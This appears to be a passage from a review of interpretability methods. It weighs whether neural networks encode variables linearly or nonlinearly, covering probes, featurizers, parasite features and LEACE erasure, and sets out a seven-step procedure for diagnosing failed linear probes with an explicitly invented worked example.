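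The paper concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly in the five cases where only the nonlinear probe succeeded. But neither lens is a linear probe trained on the task. Such a probe could find the answer if the model encodes it along directions that its output layer doesn't read, as it may. Without that test, these cases may just as well be basis mismatches.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same activation vectors. At the layers it reports, a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units improved on the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points. This small gain is evidence against a substantial nonlinear component for those tasks, although an ordinary nonlinear probe can miss one, as it did in the small GRUs.

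Interventions would be stronger evidence than probes. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, claims to have found a nonlinear feature in two chat models, using an edit whose linear version largely failed. Such a result is hard to weigh, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that learned nonlinear maps can score almost perfectly at every stage of a network's training. The onion edit is more convincing because its formula is simple, the gates gave reason to expect it in advance, and the edit did much worse on small networks with a different code.

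*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. The evidence fits that view. The case for a nonlinear code is strong for small GRUs on one task and fairly good for one LSTM, but the results described here include no comparable demonstration for a large language model.

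Nonlinear codes may also be hard to notice in large models, because a linear probe can succeed on a curved representation if the activation vector has enough dimensions. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed points from a square through a fixed nonlinear function and then through an untrained network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly.

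They then reversed the test and measured how much of the activation vector's variance a linear function of the two coordinates could explain. It explained about 20% for the untrained network with 1,024 units and 99% for a network they had trained, with a penalty on large weights, to output the coordinates. Six pretrained image models fell between these values in a similar comparison. But a low share doesn't prove that an encoding is nonlinear, because the share also falls when a model encodes many other properties of the image linearly.

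## Whether the difference lies in the network or in the description

Othello-GPT turned out to encode the black and white discs linearly when they are described another way, while the small GRUs seem to encode their tokens nonlinearly. A sceptic could object that this contrast has more to do with how researchers describe the variables than with the networks themselves.

### The renaming argument

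The objection has two premises. The first is that any encoding that keeps a variable's values apart becomes linear if we redefine the variable. If a network stores x as g(x), where g is invertible, we can define a new variable y = g(x), which the network stores linearly. The second is that nothing determines which variable is the right one to use. Activations come without labels, and anyone who knows either x or y can work out the other. It would follow that "basis mismatch" and "nonlinear encoding" are two descriptions of one fact. Smith's strong version of the linear representation hypothesis could then never be false, because redefining the variable would remove every counterexample.

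The premise about names has some formal support. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that if a simple causal model correctly describes a network, it also describes any version of the network rewritten through an invertible change of variables. Exact agreement between the model and the network under corresponding interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

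The premise about renaming fails for many variables taken one at a time. In the earlier code h = a + 0.1b, a linear probe cannot read b. Renaming b alone doesn't help, because b has only two values, and any new pair of numbers is a multiple of the old pair plus a constant. We could instead treat h as a single variable with four values, which is trivially linear, but then a and b would not have separate places in the code.

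It doesn't help to replace a and b with another pair of yes-or-no variables that together distinguish the four cases. A linear probe for each variable puts a single cut-off on h, and two cut-offs divide a line into at most three regions. Separating four cases takes four regions, so at least one probe must misclassify a case.

The color of an Othello disc also has only two values, so the successful recoding had to add another variable, the side to move. In that network, the recoding gave the owner of each disc its own direction. Whether such a recoding exists depends on the network, which already limits the sceptic's conclusion.

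### The gravity neuron

The argument is strongest when a new name involves no other variable. Nanda and colleagues give an example of this, a thought experiment that Wattenberg contributed. Suppose a network has a perfect model of the physical world and computes the gravitational force between two objects with Newton's law,

F = Gm₁m₂/d²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and d is the distance. A researcher finds a neuron whose value is d². Does the network encode distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly? Their answer is that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

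If we fit a linear regression as a probe to predict d from the neuron's activation at the distances 1, 2, …, 10, the best prediction is 2.18 + 0.0863d². It explains 95% of the variance in d, so a researcher could easily mistake the probe for a success.

| Distance | Neuron | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.81 |
| 20 (outside the training range) | 400 | 36.71 |

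A regression for d² would make no errors at any of these distances.

Interventions don't settle the matter either. Setting the neuron to 100 makes the network compute the force at a distance of 10, which is the same as a squared distance of 100. Adding 3 to the neuron always raises the squared distance by 3, but the change in distance depends on the starting point: objects 1 unit apart move to 2 units apart, while objects 10 units apart move to about 10.15. Both sides would predict this from the formula, so it doesn't favor either one.

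Philosophical accounts of representation have the same difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says that a part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The neuron meets these conditions equally for d and d². It carries the same information about both, and the network uses that information. If the neuron's value is 36 when the objects are 5 units apart, it misrepresents d² as 36 instead of 25 and d as 6 instead of 5. The conditions can therefore rule out variables that the network ignores, but they don't determine whether the neuron represents d or d².

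### The same problem for nonlinear methods

Renaming adjusts the variable to fit a fixed encoding. A researcher can instead keep the variable fixed and adjust the featurizer, the invertible function that converts activations into separate variables. If any featurizer is allowed, this succeeds far too often to be informative.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any neural network that solves it. An algorithm here is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. They match if interchange interventions on the featurizer's coordinates always change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers only copied values that real inputs, or earlier copies, can produce. It assumes that:

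1. The inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every possible output is reachable from every layer by some choice of activations.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Such a match exists because an unrestricted featurizer can work like a lookup table if every input has its own activation vector. It identifies the input, computes the algorithm's variable and writes the result into one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep the remaining information. After the researcher changes that coordinate, the inverse function can return whatever activation vector makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. The featurizer then performs the computation that the researcher hoped to find in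 the network.

The paper also tested whether such featurizers can be learned. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. The researchers trained a small three-layer network to over 99% accuracy and compared it with three candidate algorithms. With a rotation as the featurizer, two algorithms that first check one or both pairs for equality fit the early layers well but the third layer much less. With a ten-layer invertible network as the featurizer, both fit every layer almost perfectly. The choice of featurizer would therefore change a researcher's conclusion about where the network computes equality. The most complex featurizer was over 80% accurate even on a network with random weights.

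The other task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each prompt mentions two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable that encodes whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but nonlinear featurizers matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect even before training, when the models' weights were random. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so this result goes beyond it. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer featurizer was nearly perfect throughout training, while featurizers with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear featurizers followed the model's accuracy more closely and became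 nearly perfect only at the end.

The researchers share the intuition that this last result supports linear codes, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear featurizers sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. There is no accepted rule for how much complexity to allow between a linear method, which can miss a nonlinear code, and an unrestricted method, which finds one everywhere.

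### Does a match explain anything?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and place it in an older debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and program states is allowed, almost any physical system runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues grant that the network implements every matched algorithm in a minimal sense, relative to the class of mappings allowed. The mapping provides a way to control the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behavior.

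Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits for the two-pairs task. The first computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results agree. The second computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Since the second pair matches exactly when the first result equals the final answer, an invertible renaming turns the second circuit into the first. But changing only the first result in the renamed circuit requires replacing a rule in the second circuit so that it depends on two objects instead of four. Many people would say that the second circuit never checks the second pair on its own, and Geiger and colleagues attribute that intuition to what makes a good explanation.

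They also argue that the required mappings are suspect because they are so complex, and say that even multi-layer invertible networks could not learn them. In the two-pairs task, that was true only of the algorithm that begins by copying the first object. Its score stayed near 50% with every featurizer, probably because they were all too small. The other two algorithms were easy to match, so the difficulty of learning a mapping doesn't protect against spurious matches.

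Restricting the featurizer to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. If we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no connections to later layers, it can't affect the output. But intervening along the diagonal halfway between this neuron's axis and the axis that controls whether the verb is plural can make it look as if gender determined number. If a masculine and a feminine subject have the coordinates (−1, 0) and (1, 0) on these two axes, copying the feminine subject's component along the diagonal into the masculine run changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which moves the model towards a plural verb.

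Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a "parasite feature" whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another changes the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They then trained a map consisting of a rotation and a linear function of just two coordinates, which made the gender of the subject control the number of the verb in Pythia-1b.

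They also examined a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map did. When the researchers removed the plane it used, however, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The plane is enough to control the carry, but the model hardly seems to need it. (The evidence is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.)

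The shape of the plane was also suspicious, because one diagonal separated the inputs but the perpendicular one changed the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

### What later layers read

If neither names nor mappings can be left unrestricted, researchers need some way to choose between them. The most obvious proposal, to prefer the variable that later layers receive directly, only repeats the renaming argument, because it would favor whatever number a neuron happens to contain. In the gravity example, it would favor d², because every neuron in the next layer multiplies the gravity neuron's value by a weight and so receives a multiple of d².

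It's more informative to ask what the later layers calculate. The table gives four possibilities, with the masses and the speed held constant.

| Later calculation | Formula | Linear in |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | Gm₁m₂/d² | 1/d² |
| Logarithm of the force | ln(Gm₁m₂) − 2 ln d | ln d |
| Travel time at speed v | d/v | d |
| Surface area of a sphere of radius d | 4πd² | d² |

The force in Newton's law is linear in 1/d², so the network still has to take a reciprocal, and squared distance isn't quite the natural variable. If the next layer instead took the square root and everything after it used the result, it would be reasonable to call distance the network's variable and the neuron's value an intermediate step. If a later neuron only checked whether the objects were more than 5 units apart, there would be no reason to prefer either name, because d exceeds 5 exactly when d² exceeds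 25.

The proposal works much better for Othello-GPT, where a neuron that detects a legal move responds to "mine" and "yours" regardless of which is black and which is white. It also supports calling the onion code nonlinear, since the GRU can output a later token only after removing the earlier ones from its state.

### One description for many uses

A name for a variable is better justified if several parts of the network use the variable in the form the name describes, as attention heads and neurons in Othello-GPT do with "mine" and "yours". We can't make this comparison in a network that computes only gravitational force, because it uses the neuron only once.

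A network that performed all four calculations in the table would not settle the question either, because each formula is linear in a different variable. The neuron would be linear for the part that computes the surface area and nonlinear for the part that computes the travel time. Whether it counts as linear therefore depends on both the neuron and the calculation that uses it.

Looking at several uses can at least expose an arbitrary connection. Sutter and colleagues found that their method could also link the carried digit to changes in the answer other than 10. No sensible method of addition would use the carry that way, so producing one chosen effect is poor evidence that the model connects the carry to that effect.

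### Simplicity

Choosing the variable that requires the simplest map from the activations may only move the complexity into the variable's definition. For the gravity neuron, d² can be read off unchanged, while d requires a square root. But defining d² takes a squaring, so the two are roughly tied if we count both the map and the definition.

Counting both works better for Othello-GPT, where one simple change of labels makes nonlinear probes unnecessary. At the other extreme, an eight-layer featurizer that finds a single binary variable in a random network is too complex for what it finds by any reasonable standard.

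Between these extremes, the choice depends on how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that researchers had the same dispute about probes. They proposed measuring how well a probe can memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe that gives the shortest description of the data, but never agreed on one answer.

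Even linear maps vary in how much they can distort the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't make any vector longer. Such a map can't amplify a faint signal, as a probe could with the tiny additional circles for the days of the week. But this restriction wouldn't help us choose between d and d², since we can make the weight for either as small as we like by rescaling the units.

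### Unseen inputs

Geiger and colleagues think that a good explanation should predict what a system does on untested inputs. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by judging sameness, the same method should work with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this helped predict the models' behavior on changed versions of a task. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, the currency might change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

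The best proposal for rejecting spurious featurizers is to test them on content that was absent from training. In the Pythia experiment, the learned featurizer did badly on test prompts whose names had not appeared in the training prompts. An ordinary test set had not revealed the problem because its new prompts reused the training names.

Passing such a test doesn't guarantee passing the next one. A comment on *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic* shows how to construct a second model that behaves identically on every input tested so far but doesn't fit the algorithm on a further input. We can't avoid assuming something about how networks generalize, but a match deserves more trust if it has survived a deliberately difficult change of inputs.

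New inputs refute the claim that the gravity neuron encodes distance linearly, since the regression predicts 36.71 at a distance of 20. They can't be used to choose between a linear map to squared distance and an exact square root for distance, because both remain correct. A small ReLU probe trained on distances up to 10 would probably also fail at 20, because it continues in a straight line beyond its training data. If that line had the square root's slope at a distance of 10, the probe would predict 25. That error would come from the type of probe and wouldn't show that the neuron had stopped encoding distance.

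### Symmetry

A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same or alters it in a simple way. The two players in Othello are interchangeable, so, as Nanda and colleagues remark, it makes sense in hindsight that the network encodes pieces as "mine" or "yours". Similarly, the symmetry in how often months appear together in text explains why models arrange them in a circle.

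In the gravity example, moving or rotating both objects together does not affect the force. This is a reason to store the distance between them instead of their separate positions, but not a reason to choose among d, d² and ln d, which all stay the same under these changes. The force also has a scale symmetry, since doubling the distance always divides it by four. In logarithms, doubling the distance adds ln 2 to ln d and subtracts 2 ln 2 from ln F. If anything, this favors ln d, which the original thought experiment does not consider.

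Researchers can use symmetry to infer which information a network can safely ignore, and sometimes what shape its representation is likely to have. Symmetry is much less useful for predicting the scale on which the network stores a single number.

### What remains of the distinction

The sceptic is right about the gravity neuron. "The network encodes squared distance linearly" and "the network encodes distance nonlinearly" are both true, and they predict the same result for every experiment. They seem to disagree only when the variable is left out. A claim that an encoding is linear should therefore name both the variable and the probe or part of the network that is supposed to use it. For example, the next layer can read squared distance linearly from this neuron, but not travel time.

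We can learn what training produced from a claim that an encoding is nonlinear only if the claim limits which featurizers are allowed. Without a limit, the claim would also be true of variables in networks with random weights. The formula for the onion edit sets such a limit. The parasite features show that a limit isn't enough on its own, even when it allows only linear maps. We also need evidence that the network uses the variable in normal runs.

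When variables share the same dimensions, part of the distinction does not depend on how we name them. We can ask whether some set of independent variables carries the same information as the original ones and gives each variable its own linear subspace. No such set exists for h = a + 0.1b. Nanda and colleagues found one for the discs in Othello-GPT. Csordás and colleagues tried single tokens and pairs of neighboring tokens for the smallest GRUs, and neither worked. Some other linear description might still exist, so their result is not a proof, but renaming the 30 tokens would not change it.

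## A sequence of tests for a failed probe

When a linear probe fails on a variable that the network seems to use, a researcher can narrow down the cause in seven steps, starting with quick checks of the data and ending with edits to the network. The order matters because bad data or an unsuitable label can make a linear code look nonlinear in every later test.

### Step 1: Check the data and train other probes

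The first test compares the probe's accuracy with that of guessing. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a probe can be 90% accurate without using the activations, so balanced accuracy or AUROC is a better measure. To test whether the probe had enough data, we can train it on half the examples and then on all of them. If its accuracy on new examples is still rising, it needs more data. A weaker penalty on the weights or a different training algorithm may also help.

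If the linear probe still fails, the next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same activations, which also takes plenty of data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes in 72 settings with 300 examples each. A small neural network typically scored 0.015 lower in AUROC than a linear probe, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary scored 0.068 lower. With so few examples, a nonlinear probe's failure is weak evidence about the encoding.

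If both probes fail despite plenty of data, the information may be missing at that layer and position. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), linear probes on the image model DINOv3 made much larger errors on intense cases of a physical phenomenon than on moderate ones. Probes built from a two-layer network and a small transformer had the same problem, so the paper concludes that the model itself represents the intense cases poorly.

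But *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a negative probe result is only weak evidence of absence. Both kinds of probe failed on the small GRUs with onion codes, although these networks had stored the tokens. Before concluding that the variable is missing, we should probe other layers and positions, and check whether changing the variable in the input changes the network's output.

If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, we should train the same two probes on a copy of the network with random weights. If the nonlinear probe does equally well on that copy, it is probably computing the variable itself from traces of the input. For Othello-GPT, this check correctly showed that training had produced something new.

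A higher score from a nonlinear probe than from a linear one isn't enough to show that the encoding is nonlinear. The gap was more than 20 points for Othello-GPT, whose encoding turned out to be linear under other labels. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026), however, treats this gap as a measure of how nonlinear the encoding is.

### Step 2: Check what the nonlinear probe has learned by itself

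A large enough probe can memorize the answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also trained probes on a control task, where each distinct word had one random tag everywhere it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

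| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points better at memorizing, so its small advantage is not evidence of a nonlinear code. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalizing large weights or using fewer training examples could also help. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not help consistently.

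*Steerable but Not Decodable* shows how a probe's result can mislead without this check. A nonlinear probe seemed to read an object's color from six language models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time. But it did at least as well on the control task, at 88 to 99%.

The control should test for the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Vectors from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for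 the other.

*Excess Separability* adds a different control, the best classifier a researcher can build from surface differences between the classes. Such differences can cause errors in linear probes too. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful prompts on one model were 94 to 99.7% accurate on familiar data but 24 to 38% accurate on data from other sources. Classifiers in the same study flagged 40 to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

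*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity, arguing that a control task gives "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb, so the task rewards pure memorization and does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe, although its other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A layer that makes words easy to identify also makes their random tags easy to learn, so selectivity partly depends on the layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so the probe's size does not need tuning.

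A control task is an easy way to catch memorization. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe has used, not that the variable is absent.

High selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the variable either. If the target is the product of two linearly encoded variables, like the color of an Othello disc, a nonlinear probe can multiply them and score almost perfectly on the real labels while failing on random ones. Limiting the probe's size won't prevent this, because two hidden units are enough for the multiplication. Control tasks therefore can't distinguish a change of variable from a nonlinear encoding.

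### Step 3: Split the data by context

To look for a change of variable, we list the context variables that might alter how the target relates to the network's own variables, such as whose turn it is, who is speaking, or whether a sentence contains a negation. For each context variable, we group the examples by its value and train a separate linear probe on each group.

A probe trained on all the data can fail even if probes trained on each group separately succeed, because the groups' directions may cancel. Suppose the groups are the same size and their activations have the same mean and covariance. The weights of a least-squares probe trained on all the data then equal the average of the weights from the separate groups, which is zero for two groups with opposite weights.

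| Result within the groups | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All probes succeed, with the same direction | The context does not change the direction. If the probe for all the data fails, the context may shift the cut-off. |
| All probes succeed, with opposite directions | The target is the product of the context and an encoded variable, as in Othello-GPT. |
| All probes succeed, with directions at other angles | The context may rotate a feature within a plane, or the network may use different features in each group. |
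| No probe succeeds | This context variable does not explain the failure. |

Comparing probe directions requires a baseline, because two probes for the same feature can differ through noise alone. We can get one by splitting a group in half, training a probe on each half, and measuring the cosine similarity between the two directions. Noël (2026) did this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* for directions meant to detect whether a language model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël computed each direction by subtracting the average activations for prompts that suggest ordinary use from those for prompts that announce a test. Two directions from the same pair of wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for different pairs. A low similarity between groups may therefore come from differences in wording rather than context.

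Applying each group's probe to the other groups is a useful second check. If two groups have opposite directions, each group's probe should do much worse than chance on the other, which is hard to explain by noise.

A context variable missing from the list can hide a linear code, and no list is certain to be complete. Nanda found such a variable in Othello-GPT by studying a neuron whose behavior changed from turn to turn, so it may help to inspect units that respond to the target in only some situations. Splitting the data leaves less in each group, and if we try many splits, some may look good by luck, so we should test any promising split on fresh examples. A split can also make the target almost constant within a group, so we have to compare each probe with always guessing the most common value in its group.

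### Step 4: Refit the linear probe with other targets

If the directions flip, we can relabel the target relative to the context, for instance as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A single linear probe trained on all the data should then do about as well as the separate probes. If it doesn't, the relation to the context is probably more complicated than a flip.

For a cyclic variable, we can replace the single number d with two targets, cos(2πd/T) and sin(2πd/T), and try several periods T, such as 7, 7/2 and 7/3 for the days of the week. For whole numbers, the periods of the helix are a good starting point.

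A good fit to a sine and a cosine doesn't prove that the days lie on a circle. If the average vectors of the seven days are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any seven points. As a control, we can place the days around the circle in random orders and refit the probe. If calendar order does no better, the fit is not evidence of a circle. A stricter test is to reduce the activations to a few dimensions, train the probe without one of the days, and check whether it places that day in the gap between its neighbors.

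Each new set of labels gives the probe another chance to succeed by accident. The labels should therefore follow a simple rule and correctly predict how editing the model's activations changes its output, as they did for Othello-GPT.

### Step 5: Plot the class averages and test whether the feature splits

Next, we average the activation vectors for each value of the variable and plot the averages in their leading principal components. Averages along a line suggest a one-dimensional feature, while averages in a ring suggest a circular one. If the averages are all equally far apart, the network may have a separate direction for each value. If they all coincide, there is nothing for a linear probe to find under these labels, and we should repeat the plot with the labels from steps 3 and 4.

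Noise can make class averages appear to lie in separate directions. If each of d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average of N vectors typically lies σ√(d/N) from its true position. With 512 coordinates, σ = 1 and 100 examples per class, this distance is about 2.3. Even if the variable has no effect, the averages will then lie about 2.3 from the center and almost equally far from one another. With 10,000 examples per class, the distance from the center falls to 0.23. Plotting the averages separately for two halves of the data should reveal the problem, because only real differences will appear in both.

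If the individual vectors for different values don't overlap too much, the separability and mixture indices can help show whether the shape splits into simpler features. We should compute the indices on individual vectors, not averages, and compare them with those of a Gaussian cloud of the same size.

### Step 6: Edit the best candidate

We can now test whether the network uses the candidate direction or subspace by editing it. The test is most informative where rival descriptions predict different outputs. An edit of the same size in a random subspace serves as a control.

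A linear edit can change the output by moving a correlated feature. Suppose the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction of another variable that the network uses. Moving the activation vector 6.7 units along the probe's direction also moves it about 2 units along the other one, which may be enough to change the output. We should therefore be suspicious if an edit has to be several times larger than the usual distance between the classes. We can also remove the overlap with the suspected feature from the edit and see whether the edit still works. Because of parasite features, even when a copy succeeds, we should also check that removing the subspace harms the network.

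When an edit fails, the network may still use the variable. The edit may have come after the network had already used the information, or the search for a subspace may have settled on a poor solution. We can restart the search from several random points and run it on a network known to have a linear code, as Csordás and colleagues did with their GRUs trained without feedback. We can also write an artificial variable into the activations along a random direction and check that the search recovers it.

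An edit can succeed even when every probe has failed, so a researcher should still try one. In the five cases where every decoder in *Steerable but Not Decodable* failed, adding a vector still made the model perform the task, with success rates between 0.46 and 0.90.

If linear edits fail and the controls succeed, the next step is a nonlinear edit. It needs a restricted form, such as the formula for the onion code, because flexible nonlinear maps can score almost perfectly even on untrained networks. It should also work on inputs unlike those used to fit it.

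### Step 7: Remove the linear information

The last test removes everything that a linear probe could use and checks what remains. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for this removal. The formula relies on the fact that a linear probe trained to minimize a convex loss, as in logistic or least-squares regression, can't beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every class.

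One half of the proof is short. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. That score is wᵀμ + b, where μ is the class's average activation vector. If all classes have the same μ, they also have the same average score, and a probe that always outputs this score does at least as well. (As with the Othello discs, a linear rule may still beat guessing in accuracy.)

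LEACE makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄).

Here h̄ is the overall average, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

For example, let h = (z + t, t), where z and t are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting the first coordinate to zero erases z, but it leaves (0, t) and moves the vector by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE gives (t, t), which also erases z but moves the vector by an average squared distance of only 1.

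After the erasure, we run the nonlinear probe and the network again. Rerunning a linear probe would tell us nothing, because LEACE guarantees that it fails on the data used to fit the eraser. If the network's performance drops far more than when we remove a random subspace of the same size, the network relied on the linear information. The *LEACE* paper erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. The size of the drop in performance also depends partly on the eraser. With SAL, an older and less precise eraser, the loss rose to 3.24, presumably because SAL also damaged other features.

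If the nonlinear probe still succeeds, the network may encode the feature nonlinearly, but there are more ordinary explanations. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier subtracted everything in the activations that a linear regression could predict from the molecules' chemical composition, then tried to recover their average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what was left. Linear regression explained none of the variance in mass, but boosted decision trees explained 68 to 95% of it, because nonlinear functions of the composition remained. The network may compute these functions without using them to represent composition, so this result alone is weak evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

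The labels also affect what LEACE erases. If we label the day of the week with a single number, LEACE removes only one direction and leaves the rest of the circle's plane, whereas labelling it with seven classes removes the whole plane.

When a context variable reverses the code, the class averages are already almost equal, so LEACE has almost nothing to remove. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in chest X-rays. After they erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, linear probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same leak appeared in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. It's therefore worth probing within each group from step 3 after the erasure. The paper also gives a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within groups.

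### Signatures of the five cases

The table gives the results we would expect if every test worked as intended.

| Case | Linear probe, original target | Nonlinear probe | Change that makes a linear probe work | Linear edit | After LEACE with the original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of axes | Fails on single neurons, succeeds on the whole vector | Succeeds | Using the whole vector | Works along the probe's direction | Variable gone, behavior impaired |
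| Change of variable | Fails or does poorly | Succeeds | Splitting by context or relabeling | Works for the relabeled variable | Variable and behavior largely survive |
| Multidimensional feature | Fails on a single number, may succeed on separate values | Succeeds | Predicting several coordinates | Works on the whole subspace | Part survives if erased as one number, little if erased as classes |
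| Nonlinear encoding | Fails or does poorly | May succeed or fail | None found | Fails, but a restricted nonlinear edit works | Variable and behavior largely survive |
| Missing information | Fails | Fails, or does no better than on a random network | None | No specific effect | Nothing to remove, behavior survives |

A change of variable with an unlisted context looks much like a nonlinear encoding. The main difference is whether anyone has found the right labels, so failed linear tests alone can't show that the encoding is nonlinear. The case for a nonlinear encoding is much stronger if a simple nonlinear edit succeeds and something about the network, such as the gates in the GRUs, explains why. Real cases can also combine two rows, as in the following example.

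### An invented example

Suppose a language model is given stories about a walk and outputs the direction from the walker to a landmark, as one of eight compass directions. It is right 95% of the time. The walker faces north, east, south or west, and all combinations of heading and landmark direction are equally common. We have 40,000 stories and activation vectors of 512 numbers. The model and all its results are invented.

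A linear probe for the compass direction is 12.5% accurate, which is chance, while a nonlinear probe reaches 96%. On a random network, neither exceeds 17%. For a control task, we assign each landmark's name a random compass direction, and the nonlinear probe scores 30%. Its selectivity is the difference, 66 points, so memorization doesn't explain its accuracy.

We first split the stories by length, and the linear probes stay at chance. They reach 99% accuracy in all four groups when we split the stories by the walker's heading instead. We then train each probe on half of a group and compare the directions the probes use to predict how far north the landmark is. Directions from two halves of the same group have a cosine similarity of 0.90. The similarity is −0.90 between the groups facing north and south, and about 0 between those facing north and east. If we had compared only north and east,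 we might have concluded that the model uses unrelated features for the two headings.

The direction seems to turn by 90 degrees whenever the walker does. This is what we would expect if the model stores where the landmark is relative to the walker. Let α be the landmark's compass angle, β the walker's heading and ρ the angle between them, all measured clockwise, so that α = ρ + β. Then

cos α = cos β cos ρ − sin β sin ρ.

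If the model stores cos ρ and sin ρ, the weights for "north" are (1, 0) when the walker faces north, (0, −1) for east, (−1, 0) for south and (0, 1) for west. They add up to zero, which explains why the probe trained on all the stories failed.

With the labels "ahead", "ahead to the right" and so on, a single linear probe is 99% accurate on all the stories, and regressions on cos ρ and sin ρ have an R² of 0.96. The class averages for the compass directions lie within about 0.05 of a single point, but the averages for the relative directions form a regular octagon with a radius of 1. Without noise, the octagon has a separability index of 1 bit and a mixture index of 0.25, so it doesn't split into two independent features.

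To test how the model uses this plane, we take a story in which the walker faces north and the landmark is straight ahead, to the north. We copy the plane's contents into a story in which the walker faces east. The model should now answer "east" if the plane stores the relative direction and "north" if it stores the compass direction. Over many such pairs, the model gives the relative-direction answer 92% of the time and the compass-direction answer 2% of the time.

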